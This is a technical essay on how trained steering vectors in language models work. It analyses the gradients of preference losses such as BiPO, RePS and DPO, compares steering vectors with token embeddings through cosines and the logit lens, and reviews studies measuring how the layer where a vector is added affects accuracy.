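All three contain a sum over every token of a response, and context enters through the Jacobians in the same way. Preference training adds a contrast with the rejected response and a scalar that multiplies the whole pair's contribution.

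Only the scalar directly compares whole responses. It depends on every token of both responses and shrinks as the preferred response's margin M grows. In the example, 1 − σ falls from 0.5 at the start of BiPO training to 0.21 at M = 13. But the scalar only changes how much one pair counts relative to the others. Because it multiplies all the tokens of a pair equally, it can't turn a preference for certain words into a preference for a certain structure.

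BiPO's reference model affects the gradient only through this scalar, because the terms ℓ(y⁺, 0) and ℓ(y⁻, 0) don't contain v and enter only through M. These terms let the scalar shrink before the preferred response has become more likely than the rejected one. This is one way the reference could hold BiPO back, as Wu and colleagues suspect it does.

BiPO can work well on a large model when the behaviour is less strange. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used it to make Llama-3.1-70B warmer or colder in conversation. Ratings from 297 people of how much the model sought a relationship rose steadily with the vector's strength, and coherence dropped only slightly. Kirk and colleagues trained on nearly 16,000 examples, compared with 72 per concept for RePS, so the amount of data could also explain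 their success.

If v starts at zero, as it does in Cao and colleagues' algorithm, the random sign d has no effect on the first update. Adding or subtracting a zero vector leaves the model unchanged, and the two signs in the formula cancel. The sign matters once v is nonzero, because v must then work both when added and when subtracted.

RePS's suppression term has a different kind of gradient, one that contains the hidden states themselves, because the amount the term removes depends on how far each state already points along v. The term rewards a direction that the model's states point along when it reads the preferred text. Wu and colleagues found that RePS vectors detected concepts less well than language-modelling ones, although this term might be expected to make v a better detector. The term may have too little influence. In the worked example, its scalar is only 0.15, and without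 a large β its coefficients are also much smaller than the one on the preferred response in Δ⁺.

### Last-layer vectors count tokens

If v goes in after the last layer, and we leave the final normalisation aside, every Jacobian is the identity matrix. The gradient for a response then reduces to a count of its tokens:

G(y) = Σₖ (number of times k occurs − number of times the model expected k) × w[k]

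If "roulette" occurs three times and its expected count under the model is 0.1, its row gets a coefficient of 2.9, while five occurrences of "the" against an expected 5.2 give a coefficient of −0.2. Word order affects the coefficients only by changing the expected counts. BiPO subtracts the same kind of count for the rejected response, which leaves differences between token rows.

The trained vector still adds a fixed offset to the logits, as any vector added here must, but it need not resemble any particular token. The unembedding matrix has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and a hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so almost any vector can be written as a combination of rows.

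Im and Li's setting is an especially clear example, although they fine-tuned model weights rather than training a steering vector. They asked Llama-2-7B whether it would say a given statement. The preferred answer was "Yes" for the half of the statements that fitted a chosen persona and "No" for the other half. If we tried to learn these preferences with a single last-layer vector, its constant shift towards "Yes" or "No" would help one half exactly as much as it hurt the other, as with the questions about Paris. With equal numbers of each, the DPO loss is lowest when the shift is zero, so training would leave the log-odds unchanged.

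Im and Li avoided the problem by training the unembedding matrix. Its rows multiply the hidden state, so their effect can depend on the statement. They prove that the first DPO update is proportional to the average hidden state for the persona's statements minus the average for the other statements. That difference is the formula for a difference-in-means vector, but here it is used to update the unembedding matrix instead of being added to the hidden states.

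At a middle layer, v can have more kinds of effect. Suppose one training text continues "flip like" with "cards" and another continues "a spin of the" with "roulette". A vector that raised the probability of both words everywhere would lower the loss at those two positions but raise it wherever the text had some other word, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If the later layers can turn some direction into "cards" in the first context and "roulette" in the second, that direction will fit the data better.

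Training therefore favours context-dependent directions where the model has them. The language-modelling loss already provides this incentive, because it increases when v raises the probability of a token in the wrong place. Whether a suitable direction exists depends on the layers after the point where v is added, not on the form of the loss.

### Does preference training follow differences between token embeddings?

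Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the sequence-level suggestion. In *D-STEER*, they argue that DPO fine-tuning moves a model's hidden states along the difference between the output embeddings (rows of the unembedding matrix) of the preferred and rejected completions. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves but leaves its internal concepts largely intact.

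Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, restate the derivation for two possible next tokens, a and b, after the same prompt. Both log-probabilities come from the same final state z and contain the same normalising term, log Z, where Z = Σₖ exp(w[k]·z). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w[a]·z − log Z) − (w[b]·z − log Z) = (w[a] − w[b])·z

The gradient with respect to z is w[a] − w[b] for every prompt. This is exact when the answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or "No".

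Longer responses break the cancellation. Suppose the preferred response begins "Fortunes flip" and the rejected one begins "House Martell", treating each word as one token. The model predicts "Fortunes" and "House" from the same state, so their contribution is w[Fortunes] − w[House]. But it predicts "flip" after reading "Fortunes", and "Martell" after reading "House". These states differ, and so do their normalising terms. The gradients at the second token are

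w[flip] − w̄(after "Fortunes") for the preferred response

w[Martell] − w̄(after "House") for the rejected response

The two expected rows don't cancel, because the model predicts different words at the two positions. The gradients also belong to two different hidden states, so no single state moves along their difference. A steering vector at an earlier layer does combine them, but only after each is multiplied by its own Jacobian.

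Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that for multi-token completions, the identity holds exactly only where the two completions first diverge. In the worked example above, that would cover at most one of the 20 tokens in the preferred response and one of the 30 in the rejected response. Jafari and colleagues also note that the identity does not imply a common direction across examples when the tokens differ. One pair may contrast "Fortunes" with "House", and the next "Sure" with "Sorry". A shared direction requires those differences to align, and nothing in the algebra implies that they do.

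Raina and colleagues support their argument with measurements, mainly on a Llama-2-7B model that they fine-tuned with DPO on two sets of human preferences. For each test prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer state from the fine-tuned model's state. The cosine similarities between these shifts and their average over all prompts clustered between 0.92 and 0.96. A singular value decomposition, which breaks the shifts into perpendicular directions, typically gave a second direction less than a tenth as strong as the first.

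These results suggest that DPO fine-tuning moved the measured states in nearly the same direction for every prompt. If the shift also had a similar length each time, it would act much like a fixed logit offset at those positions. However, the comparison uses one state per prompt, so it shows little about how the shift changes during a response. Raina and colleagues also don't report the cosine between the average shift and any difference of token embeddings. They use one symbol for both, but their theory needs to show that the two point the same way.

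They then subtracted the average shift from the fine-tuned model's states, and the model behaved nearly like the original again. This follows largely from the first result, because if a shift has a cosine of 0.94 with the average and about the same length, subtracting the average leaves a remainder only about a third as long as the shift. The experiment confirms that the common direction matters for behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction corresponds to particular tokens.

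In an experiment that bears more directly on embeddings, Raina and colleagues moved the original model's states along what they describe as the preferred-minus-rejected embedding difference. Alignment scores improved up to a moderate strength, beyond which the text drifted from its original meaning. The result is hard to interpret because a response of many tokens has no single output embedding, and they don't explain how they chose one. Adding such a difference at the last layer would also normally make the preferred token more likely relative to the rejected one, regardless of how DPO works, so an improvement would not show that DPO had used the same direction.

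Jafari and colleagues' own method shows that the effect of a loss depends heavily on which parameters it trains. They use the standard DPO loss to train small additions to the matrices that control attention. These additions are fixed after training, but they change how strongly each position draws on the others, so their effect on the hidden states varies with the text. When the same loss trains a last-layer vector, it can produce only a fixed offset.

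### Why the length of a response matters

The exact form of the loss may well affect the vector, for example through how it treats response length. BiPO adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. If v raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.1, a 10-token response contributes 1 to the margin and a 50-token response contributes 5. After dividing by length, as RePS does, both would contribute 0.1.

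Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) may have encountered a consequence of this in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations between human tutors and students, then trained one steering vector to capture differences between 21 tutors. Each preferred response was a tutor's actual message, and each rejected response was the fine-tuned model's attempt at the same message. Their loss resembles BiPO's but replaces the random sign with a learned strength for each tutor.

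At full strength, the vector made the model write longer messages. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the unnormalised sums, since longer tutor messages can produce larger margins, so training pushes the model too strongly to keep writing. They used half strength for their detailed examples, where the vector better balanced the tutor's style with similarity to the tutor's words.

Their explanation is plausible, but they give no message lengths and don't compare the vector with one trained on length-normalised log-probabilities. The tutors' messages may have been longer than the model's, in which case a normalised loss could also have produced a vector that lengthens responses. The logistic function partly counteracts the effect they describe, because a long response reaches a large margin sooner and the scalar then reduces the weight of its pair.

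The gradient may explain the lengthening. Wherever a tutor continued but the model gave some probability to ending the message, the expected row w̄ₜ includes the end-of-message token. Subtracting w̄ₜ pushes v away from that token. A longer message usually has more places where it could have ended, so an unnormalised sum contains more of these pushes.

A loss on whole responses would not require a sequence-level direction, because an offset on one token can control a property of the whole message, such as its length. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of stopping after each sentence, so that its messages average two sentences. An offset that lowers the log-odds of stopping by 1.1 reduces that chance to 25% and doubles the average length to four sentences.

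Lee and colleagues' vector may well have worked this way, because they added it at layer 32, the model's last. If they added it to that layer's output, as is usual, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix came after it. The vector would then be nearly a fixed logit offset, even though they trained it on whole messages with a preference loss.

The steering vector still captured something recognisable as style. In the middle part of the conversations, a judge model preferred the full-strength steered messages to the unsteered ones in 58.7% of comparisons. Steering raised the messages' similarity in meaning to the tutor's real message from 0.385 to 0.426, while word overlap fell slightly. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that steering mainly changed phrasing and the structure of the conversation. But a fixed offset could produce such changes by making praise, question marks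 or emojis more likely, with the model then building suitable sentences around them.

### A hypothesis about fluency

In the one published pair of samples at high strength, RePS vectors kept text more grammatical than language-modelling vectors did. The contrast with a rejected response might explain this. Both responses in a training pair are fluent answers to the same instruction, so they share common words, punctuation and perhaps habits of the model that wrote them. Subtracting G(y⁻) from G(y⁺) could cancel some of what they share, leaving a vector more specific to the concept. A language-modelling vector would keep the shared part, and multiplying it by a large factor could fill the text with common words. The language-modelling sample uses "is" thirteen times, which fits this explanation.

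No one has shown that this happens, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The gradient terms from the two responses cancel exactly only while the responses begin with the same tokens and the loss weights them equally. After they diverge, even the same word has a different Jacobian and a different expected row in each response. RePS, as printed, also weights the responses very unequally. In the worked example, the coefficient is 0.75 for the preferred response and 0.033 for the rejected one, so little of the shared part would cancel.

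The language-modelling loss also involves a contrast, because its gradient depends on the difference between the actual token's unembedding row and the average row, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A common word that is easy to predict therefore adds little to the gradient, with or without a rejected response.

At the start of training, the rejected response can even contribute nothing on average. Suppose it is a random sample from the unsteered model, much as in Lee and colleagues' study, and v starts at zero. At each position, w[k] − w̄ₜ averages to zero over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, by the definition of w̄ₜ, so G(y⁻) also averages to zero. The scalar is the same for every pair when v is zero, so BiPO's first step, averaged over many samples, points in the same direction as a language-modelling step. The rejected responses begin to affect the average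 direction as v grows and the steered model moves away from the model that generated them.

BiPO weights the two responses equally, so it should benefit most from any cancellation. But its vectors scored far below the other two kinds in Wu and colleagues' tests. The BiPO vectors were trained at a weaker strength, which may have hidden an advantage.

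## What can comparisons with token embeddings show?

The training losses don't determine what kind of vector training will find, so the trained vectors need to be examined. The easiest check is to compare a steering vector with the model's vectors for individual tokens, which tests the geometric claim that the steering vector lies along token directions. Wu and colleagues contrasted sequence-level directions with "word-embedding-based" ones, but they did not report cosines between their vectors and any word embedding.

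### Four comparisons

Each token has an input embedding and an unembedding row. Some models use the same matrix for both. In models that learn them separately, a steering vector v could be close to the input embedding of "roulette" but far from its unembedding row, or the reverse.

Researchers compare v with the input embeddings by computing its cosine similarity with each one and sorting the results. If "roulette" had by far the highest similarity, adding v would be like mixing a little of that word into every position the model reads. The same calculation with the unembedding rows tests whether v directly favours "roulette" as the next word.

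The logit lens also uses the unembedding rows but doesn't divide by their lengths, which can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose v is (1, 0), the row for "dice" is (3, 4) and the row for "cards" is (1, 0.75). The cosines are 0.6 for "dice" and 0.8 for "cards", so "cards" is closer in direction. But the logits are 3 and 1, so v promotes "dice" more. Published readings mix the two methods. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) ranks tokens by cosine and calls this a logit lens, while *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the model's final normalisation to the vector before multiplying it by the unembedding rows.

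The remaining comparison tests whether the top tokens account for the vector's effect. Researchers build a new vector from those tokens and check whether it also steers the model.

| Comparison | What a match would show | What the lack of a match would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with input embeddings | Adding v is like mixing a particular word into the text | No single word has this effect, though a combination might |
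| Cosine with unembedding rows | v directly favours a particular next token | The direct push is spread over many tokens |
| Logit lens | v directly favours a recognisable group of tokens | The direct push has no obvious theme, though later layers may add one |
| Rebuilding from the top tokens | The listed tokens contain enough information to reproduce the effect | The effect depends on something outside the list |

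### What chance alone would give

Even a meaningless vector has a closest token, so its cosine with that token should be compared with the level expected by chance. For a random direction in d dimensions, the cosine with a given token vector averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the token vector lies along one of them, the cosine is one coordinate of a vector of length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

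Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and a given token embedding has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 would be unusual for a token chosen in advance, but the search picks the highest cosine among about 130,000 tokens. The largest of 130,000 normally distributed values is typically 4.4 standard deviations above the average, so the highest cosine for a random vector should be about 4.4/64, or 0.07. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models have 3,584 dimensions and about 150,000 tokens, which gives nearly the same result.

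The two last-layer vectors from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* were trained with reinforcement learning. Their highest cosines with any token embedding were 0.37 in a Qwen model and 0.12 in a Llama model, both well above 0.07. If directions were random, a vector would reach 0.12 with some token about once in a billion tries, and 0.37 is 22 standard deviations from zero.

Even when a vector's cosine with a token is far above chance, only a small part of the vector may lie along the token's direction. The squared cosine gives that part as a share of the vector's squared length. This share is 14% for the Qwen vector and "To", and 1.4% for the Llama vector and its closest token. It doesn't measure how much of the vector's effect comes from the token. For example, appending "To" to the prompt reproduced about three quarters of the Qwen vector's accuracy gain.

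The calculation also assumes that directions are spread evenly, but real ones are not. For example, token vectors may share a common component. Suppose every unembedding row has a cosine of 0.4 with one shared direction, and a steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with it. The steering vector then has an average cosine of 0.12 with the entire vocabulary, and its highest cosine will be around 0.18 even if it is unrelated to any particular word. If the shared component is equally large in every row, it raises all the logits equally and so has no effect on the output. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the cosines removes this component.

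Hidden states are also uneven. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a few dimensions often have very high variance. If steering vectors and token vectors were concentrated in the same few dimensions, chance cosines would be higher. With about 1,350 effective dimensions instead of 4,096, a random vector would typically reach a cosine of 0.12. The number of effective dimensions would have to fall to about 140 for it to reach 0.37.

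A measured baseline avoids these assumptions. One could split a set of ordinary texts at random, subtract one half's average hidden state from the other's, and find the highest cosine between the result and any token embedding. Repeating this many times at the same layer would give a realistic chance level. Vectors trained for unrelated concepts would provide another baseline. If the vectors for casinos and apple trees both lie closest to the same token, the match is not specific to casinos. The 0.37 for "To" would probably stand out from both baselines, but the 0.12 might not.

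Lists of top tokens also need a baseline. Forms such as "to", "To" and "TO" usually have similar vectors, so a random direction that happens to lie near one will often lie near the others. Five related tokens at the top of a list may therefore result from a single coincidence.

### Rebuilding a vector from its top tokens

The rebuilding test comes from work on function vectors, which make a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and identified the attention heads that passed on information about the task. For GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of ten such heads to get one vector per task, without training the vector. They then tested GPT-J without examples on questions it could answer when given ten. Adding the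 vector raised its average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

The logit lens decoded many of these function vectors into words from the task's set of possible answers. Todd and colleagues therefore tested whether the top words alone were enough to reconstruct a working function vector, and found that they were not.

*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeats the test on vectors associated with particular reasoning behaviours. It decodes each vector into a score for every token, converts the 100 highest scores into probabilities, and searches for a new vector that gives the same probabilities. The new vector then replaces the original during generation. The new vectors usually failed to reproduce the full effect, although in at least one case the top tokens seemed to account for it.

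If the copy fails, something outside the top 100 tokens matters, but that could still be lower-ranked tokens. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so a complete list of logits would normally determine the vector exactly. Cutting the list at 100 discards any small offsets on the thousands of remaining tokens. A vector that slightly raised the logit of every French word might therefore fail the test even if it acted as a fixed offset. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would show whether the missing information is spread across the vocabulary.

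A successful copy wouldn't prove that the vector acts as a fixed offset either, because the copy passes through the same later layers as the original and may trigger the same context-dependent response there. Rebuilding a vector from its top tokens tests only how much of its useful content those tokens capture.

For function vectors, the tasks provide that evidence. The same antonym vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", which no fixed offset can do. Todd and colleagues similarly argue that adding a constant vector to a word's embedding can't compute its opposite. Function vectors are clearly context-dependent, but most of the answers are single words, so these tasks don't show the coordination over many tokens that "sequence-level" also implies.

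In a comparable test, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, used logistic regression to find directions in a model's hidden states that separate AI-written from human-written text. They then built a simpler detector that counts only surface features suggested by the directions' top tokens. On the benchmark MIRAGE, the simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82, while the full directions reached about 0.98 on directly generated text. The top tokens therefore captured only part of the difference between the two kinds of text.

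### What trained vectors look like through the lens

In the bias-only work, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for every layer and added them all at once. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 66% to 87%, which matched full fine-tuning. They then took the 50 tokens closest to each vector and asked the language model GPT-o3 to group them into topics.

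At layer 2, the groups included programming terms such as "tostring" and ".SQL", and names such as "Pelosi" and "Switzerland". At layer 17, the tokens included "correctness", "precision" and "answer". At layer 30, near the end of the network, they were connectives such as "Because", "Therefore" and "However", in several languages.

The interpretation of the connectives is the most plausible. Few layers remain after layer 30, so the direct path should account for much of the vector's effect, and a worked solution has many places for "Therefore". The layer-2 interpretation is much weaker. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the model draws on similarities between code and mathematical notation, and that the names come from characters in word problems, but they offered these explanations after seeing the tokens. A language model asked to sort 50 tokens into topics will usually find some. The paper's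 main text doesn't report cosines for the tokens or readings of random vectors for comparison. The accuracy gain can't confirm the interpretation of any one vector, because all the vectors worked together.

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trained similar vectors without correct answers. The model answered each problem many times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting vectors looked like noise through the first 61% of the network. "Solve" and "solving" appeared at about 70% of the depth, and "boxed", from the formatting command for a final answer, appeared at nearly 90%. Words such as "Therefore" and "Thus" appeared in the last few layers.

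Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare RePS and language-modelling vectors, and found similar readings. They used layer 20 of a 26-layer Gemma model, which is 77% of the way through, a depth at which the label-free vectors were readable. If vectors at that depth are also readable in Gemma, the two lists are unlikely to look similar merely because both are unreadable.

Vakada and colleagues also made a version that used correct answers as the reward, following Sinii and colleagues' method. Its top tokens differed from the label-free ones at all five depths they list, from 74% onwards. At the final layer, they were "To" and "of", so "To" appeared again in a second Qwen model.

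The two sets of vectors had similar effects even though their tokens differed. Accuracy on 500 problems rose from 46.8% to 72.0% with the label-free set and to 75.6% with the other. Both sets fixed 129 problems, whereas about 85 would be expected to overlap if each set had fixed problems independently. Some of the overlap is probably because certain problems are easier to fix. Still, the late-layer tokens evidently don't show what the two sets have in common.

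The part common to the two sets of vectors may lie in the early layers. The cosines between the sets were highest, at 0.22 to 0.33, in the first fifth of the network, where the lens showed only noise, and fell to about zero at the final layer. The lens output was therefore most readable where the vectors had least in common. Vakada and colleagues do not treat the tokens as proof of what either vector computes.

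Comparing a vector with token embeddings can suggest a testable explanation for a steered model's answers. Vakada and colleagues trained another vector on questions about images, with answers in a box. Its closest token at the final layer was the digit 0, with a cosine of 0.24, about three times the chance level for random directions. In a separate check, a steered model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. A direct push towards "0" could explain this, although Vakada and colleagues don't connect the two findings and may have used different vectors for them. Removing the part of the vector along the row for "0" and asking the questions again would test this explanation.

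Vectors trained with a language-modelling objective are more relevant to Wu and colleagues' suggestion. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes "instruct vectors" for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without chat training. The author trained one or more vectors per layer on conversations, with a loss computed on both the user's and the assistant's turns. The vectors made the model behave like an assistant and brought its performance close to the chat-trained version's on a small set of 25 tasks.

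In the middle and late layers, the token closest to the steering vector was mostly "user" with up to 5,000 training conversations and "assistant" with 20,000. The training text contains these role labels at the start of every turn, so promoting them helps any vector fit the text. This makes the result weaker evidence that language modelling produces vectors close to word embeddings.

The reading also doesn't show how the vectors promote the labels. As with "To" in the Qwen model, a fixed offset on "user" would raise its probability mainly where a new turn was already likely, so the conversations could stay coherent. But a context-dependent vector could produce the same pattern. The closest tokens also didn't reveal that the vectors tended to make the model write in Spanish at about three times normal strength.

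Repeating the comparison in several models helps guard against coincidence. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva derived their detection directions separately in four models, and in every one the tokens on the AI-written side included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing". Random directions would be very unlikely to produce the same formal vocabulary each time.

### Where the readings fail

When the logit lens produces no readable tokens for a vector in an early layer, this may reflect the limits of the lens more than the content of the vector. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the latest input token.

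They also measured the lens's bias, its tendency to favour some tokens regardless of context. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

These results concern whole hidden states, and only some of the problems apply to steering vectors. The lens is biased partly because it leaves out the average contribution of the later layers. A steering vector v is a change to a hidden state, so this omitted constant cancels when we subtract the logits without v from the logits with v. This may be why Vishnyakov and Gaintseva could find a recognisable formal register in directions from layers 14 to 18 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though the lens had failed on hidden states before layer 21 of the same model.

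Representational drift, where a model represents the same feature along different directions in different layers, does not cancel. Belrose and colleagues, who use this term, correct for drift with a tuned lens. Ignoring normalisation, the lens learns a matrix A and a constant b for each layer so that W(Ah + b) matches the model's final logits as closely as possible. For a steering vector, the constant cancels and the reading becomes WAv. This adds an estimate of what later layers typically do with v, but A is the same for every context, so it can't show context-dependent effects.

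Unreadable tokens in the logit lens are not evidence of a sequence-level direction, because drift can make a fixed logit offset unreadable. Suppose later layers turn v into the unembedding direction for "bridge" in the same way in every context. The logit lens would show noise, but v would add the same amount to the logit of "bridge" every time.

This affects how to interpret Nadaf's results. He made difference-in-means vectors from prompts with and without worked examples, for twelve short tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors produced the right answer over 90% of the time at their best layer and strength, but their top 50 tokens were incoherent. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

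The conclusion is probably right, but the incoherent tokens add little support, because the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens is least reliable. The tasks are better evidence, because a single vector can't favour a different capital for each country by adding a fixed offset to the token scores. When steering succeeded, the correct token ended up with a high score, so the later layers must have used these unreadable vectors to raise the scores of particular words.

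Readable tokens can also mislead. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made function vectors easier to read. The top token for the antonym vector became "opposite", and "plural" appeared near the top for the vector that turns singular nouns into plurals. But the antonym vector is meant to make the model answer "cold" after "hot", not "opposite". The top token describes the task, and the vector's effect on the answer comes from how later layers use the vector.

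*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a vector that looks different when examined with two methods. The researchers added concept vectors, such as one for "bread", to Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They then trained another vector to improve the model's reports, using fixed target answers that began with "Yes" when they had injected a concept and "No" when they had not.

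The logit lens showed a general "YES" direction in this vector. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many learned features, mainly found features for function words and punctuation. The researchers describe these as partially different aspects of the vector. The autoencoder ranking shows which features respond most to the vector, while the logit lens shows which output tokens the vector favours. A feature can respond strongly without having much influence on the next word.

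At layer 29, the vector raised the detection rate for new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. The "YES" reading suggests that the vector makes the model more likely to say yes to everything. A fixed increase in the log-odds of "Yes" could produce this result only if those log-odds were already much higher when a concept was present. The same increase could then move most of those cases past the threshold and none of the others. The logit lens can't test whether this happened, because that depends on the model's logits in each context.

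## Does the answer depend on the layer where the vector is added?

A vector added after the last layer can only act as a fixed logit offset, but the effect of one added earlier may depend on context. Two studies, neither of which trained on preferences, measured how much depth matters by training a vector at one layer at a time. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, used distillation, which trains the steered model to match a teacher model's output.

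### Accuracy by layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues added a vector to the output of one layer and trained only that vector. They did this separately for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. Layers are numbered from 0. "Sampled" means the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities, as in training, and "greedy" means it always took the most probable token.

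| Vector added at | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer (unsteered) | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| A middle layer (14 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.0 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
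| Full training of the weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closes 51% of the gap between the unsteered and fully trained Qwen models, and the layer-14 vector closes 87%. In Llama, the last-layer vector closes only 20%, compared with 88% for layer 9.

These scores give a rough idea of how much a fixed offset can achieve. If training found nearly the best last-layer vector for Qwen, no fixed offset of this kind would score much above 29.4, and the other 10.6 points of the layer-14 score would have to come from effects that depend on context.

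With greedy decoding, however, the difference shrinks to 4.6 points. Random sampling sometimes picks a poor token, and the unsteered Qwen model gains 10.5 points just from switching to greedy decoding. A fixed offset can't favour the most probable token everywhere, because that token changes from one position to the next. A middle-layer vector might do so by raising the probability of whichever token the model already ranks highest. This effect would depend on context but not on topic, tone or structure.

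Accuracy doesn't decline smoothly with depth either. In Qwen, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21, well below the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues attributed the drop to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained just after that step recovered most of the lost accuracy. The number of remaining layers therefore only partly explains the differences in accuracy.

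### The last-layer vector mostly chooses the first word

Sinii and colleagues found that the last-layer Qwen vector mainly promotes "To" as the first generated token. Appending "To" to the prompt without using the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain, with both sampling and greedy decoding. The unsteered model wrote everything after "To", so most of the improvement came from changing how the solution began. The remaining quarter could come from other first words or from small effects later in the solution.

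The Llama result is weaker. The vector was closest to the tokens "final" and "Step", and during generation it mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Appending "Step" to the prompts improved accuracy with both decoding methods, and with greedy decoding it worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps because it is still added after the first token.

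Vectors trained on a different set of problems also favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama. The favoured words therefore don't depend on one dataset, although both sets consisted of mathematics problems.

### One layer before the end

The vector for the second-to-last layer still passes through one attention block and one MLP block, both in the last layer. Sinii and colleagues could therefore keep the trained vector fixed and change where it entered the last layer.

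An attention block contains several heads. Each head uses queries and keys to compute how much weight to give each position, and values to determine what it takes from that position. The last two rows of the table show what a single head contributed beyond the effect of adding the vector after attention.

| Where the vector entered the last layer | What could respond to it | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
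| Before attention, as in training | Attention, MLP and unembedding | Full gain | Full gain |
| After attention | MLP and unembedding | Over half the gain | About 70% of the gain |
| After the whole layer | Unembedding only | Similar to the last-layer vector | Similar to the last-layer vector |
| Queries or keys of one head | That head's attention weights | Little effect | Little effect |
| Values of one head | What that head takes from each position | One head restored the full gain | No head restored it |

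The Qwen result might suggest that attention makes the vector's effect depend on context, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions with values a and b. If steering adds the same vector u to both values, the head's output becomes

0.7(a + u) + 0.3(b + u) = 0.7a + 0.3b + u

The attention weights always sum to one, so the head adds u whatever the context. This argument ignores the normalisation before attention, but another experiment supports it. A vector trained to be added directly after attention reached 38.8% accuracy, at least as good as the original vector's 36.9%.

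In Llama, Sinii and colleagues also steered whole heads, either one at a time or all but one. No single head accounted for the missing 30% of the gain, so several heads probably contribute together. Attention contributes to the original vector's effect, but a vector trained to be added after attention scored 19.9%, practically the same as the original's 20.1%.

Any context-dependence in Qwen's second-to-last vector must therefore come mainly from the MLP block and normalisation. In Sinii and colleagues' examples, the vector promotes "To" at the start, "calculations" in place of "solution", and newlines and Python comment markers in the middle of a solution. They suggest that replacing "solution" may keep the model from finishing too early. But each example is a change in probability in a single context, and a fixed offset could produce all of them.

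### What earlier vectors do to the final hidden state

Sinii and colleagues also tested whether a vector added at an early layer turns into the vector trained for a later layer. They subtracted the unsteered model's hidden states from the steered model's and measured how closely the difference at each token matched the average difference over the dataset.

If the changes are equally long, the square of the average cosine is the share of their squared length that comes from the average change, and the rest comes from variation across contexts. This resembles the proposed definition of token-level and sequence-level effects, but it splits changes in hidden states rather than in log-odds.

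| Layer of the Qwen vector | Cosine with the average change at the output | Share common to all contexts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 | 32% |
| 14 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Second-to-last | 0.92 | 85% |
| Last | 1, by construction | 100% |

These figures are the study's clearest evidence that vectors added at earlier layers have more varied effects. They are approximate, because the changes may differ in length and some directions in the final hidden state hardly affect the logits. The part of the effect that varies may also be uncoordinated from one token to the next. Even so, the second-to-last-layer vector appears to act mostly like a fixed offset, which fits its small lead over the last-layer vector with greedy decoding (39.6% vs. 38.7%).

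The change caused by an early vector soon stops resembling the vectors trained at later layers. For the layer-14 vector, the cosine is 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, 0.18 at layer 18, and 0.15 at the last layer. A cosine of 0.15 is far above chance for a model of this size, but the two directions are still largely different.

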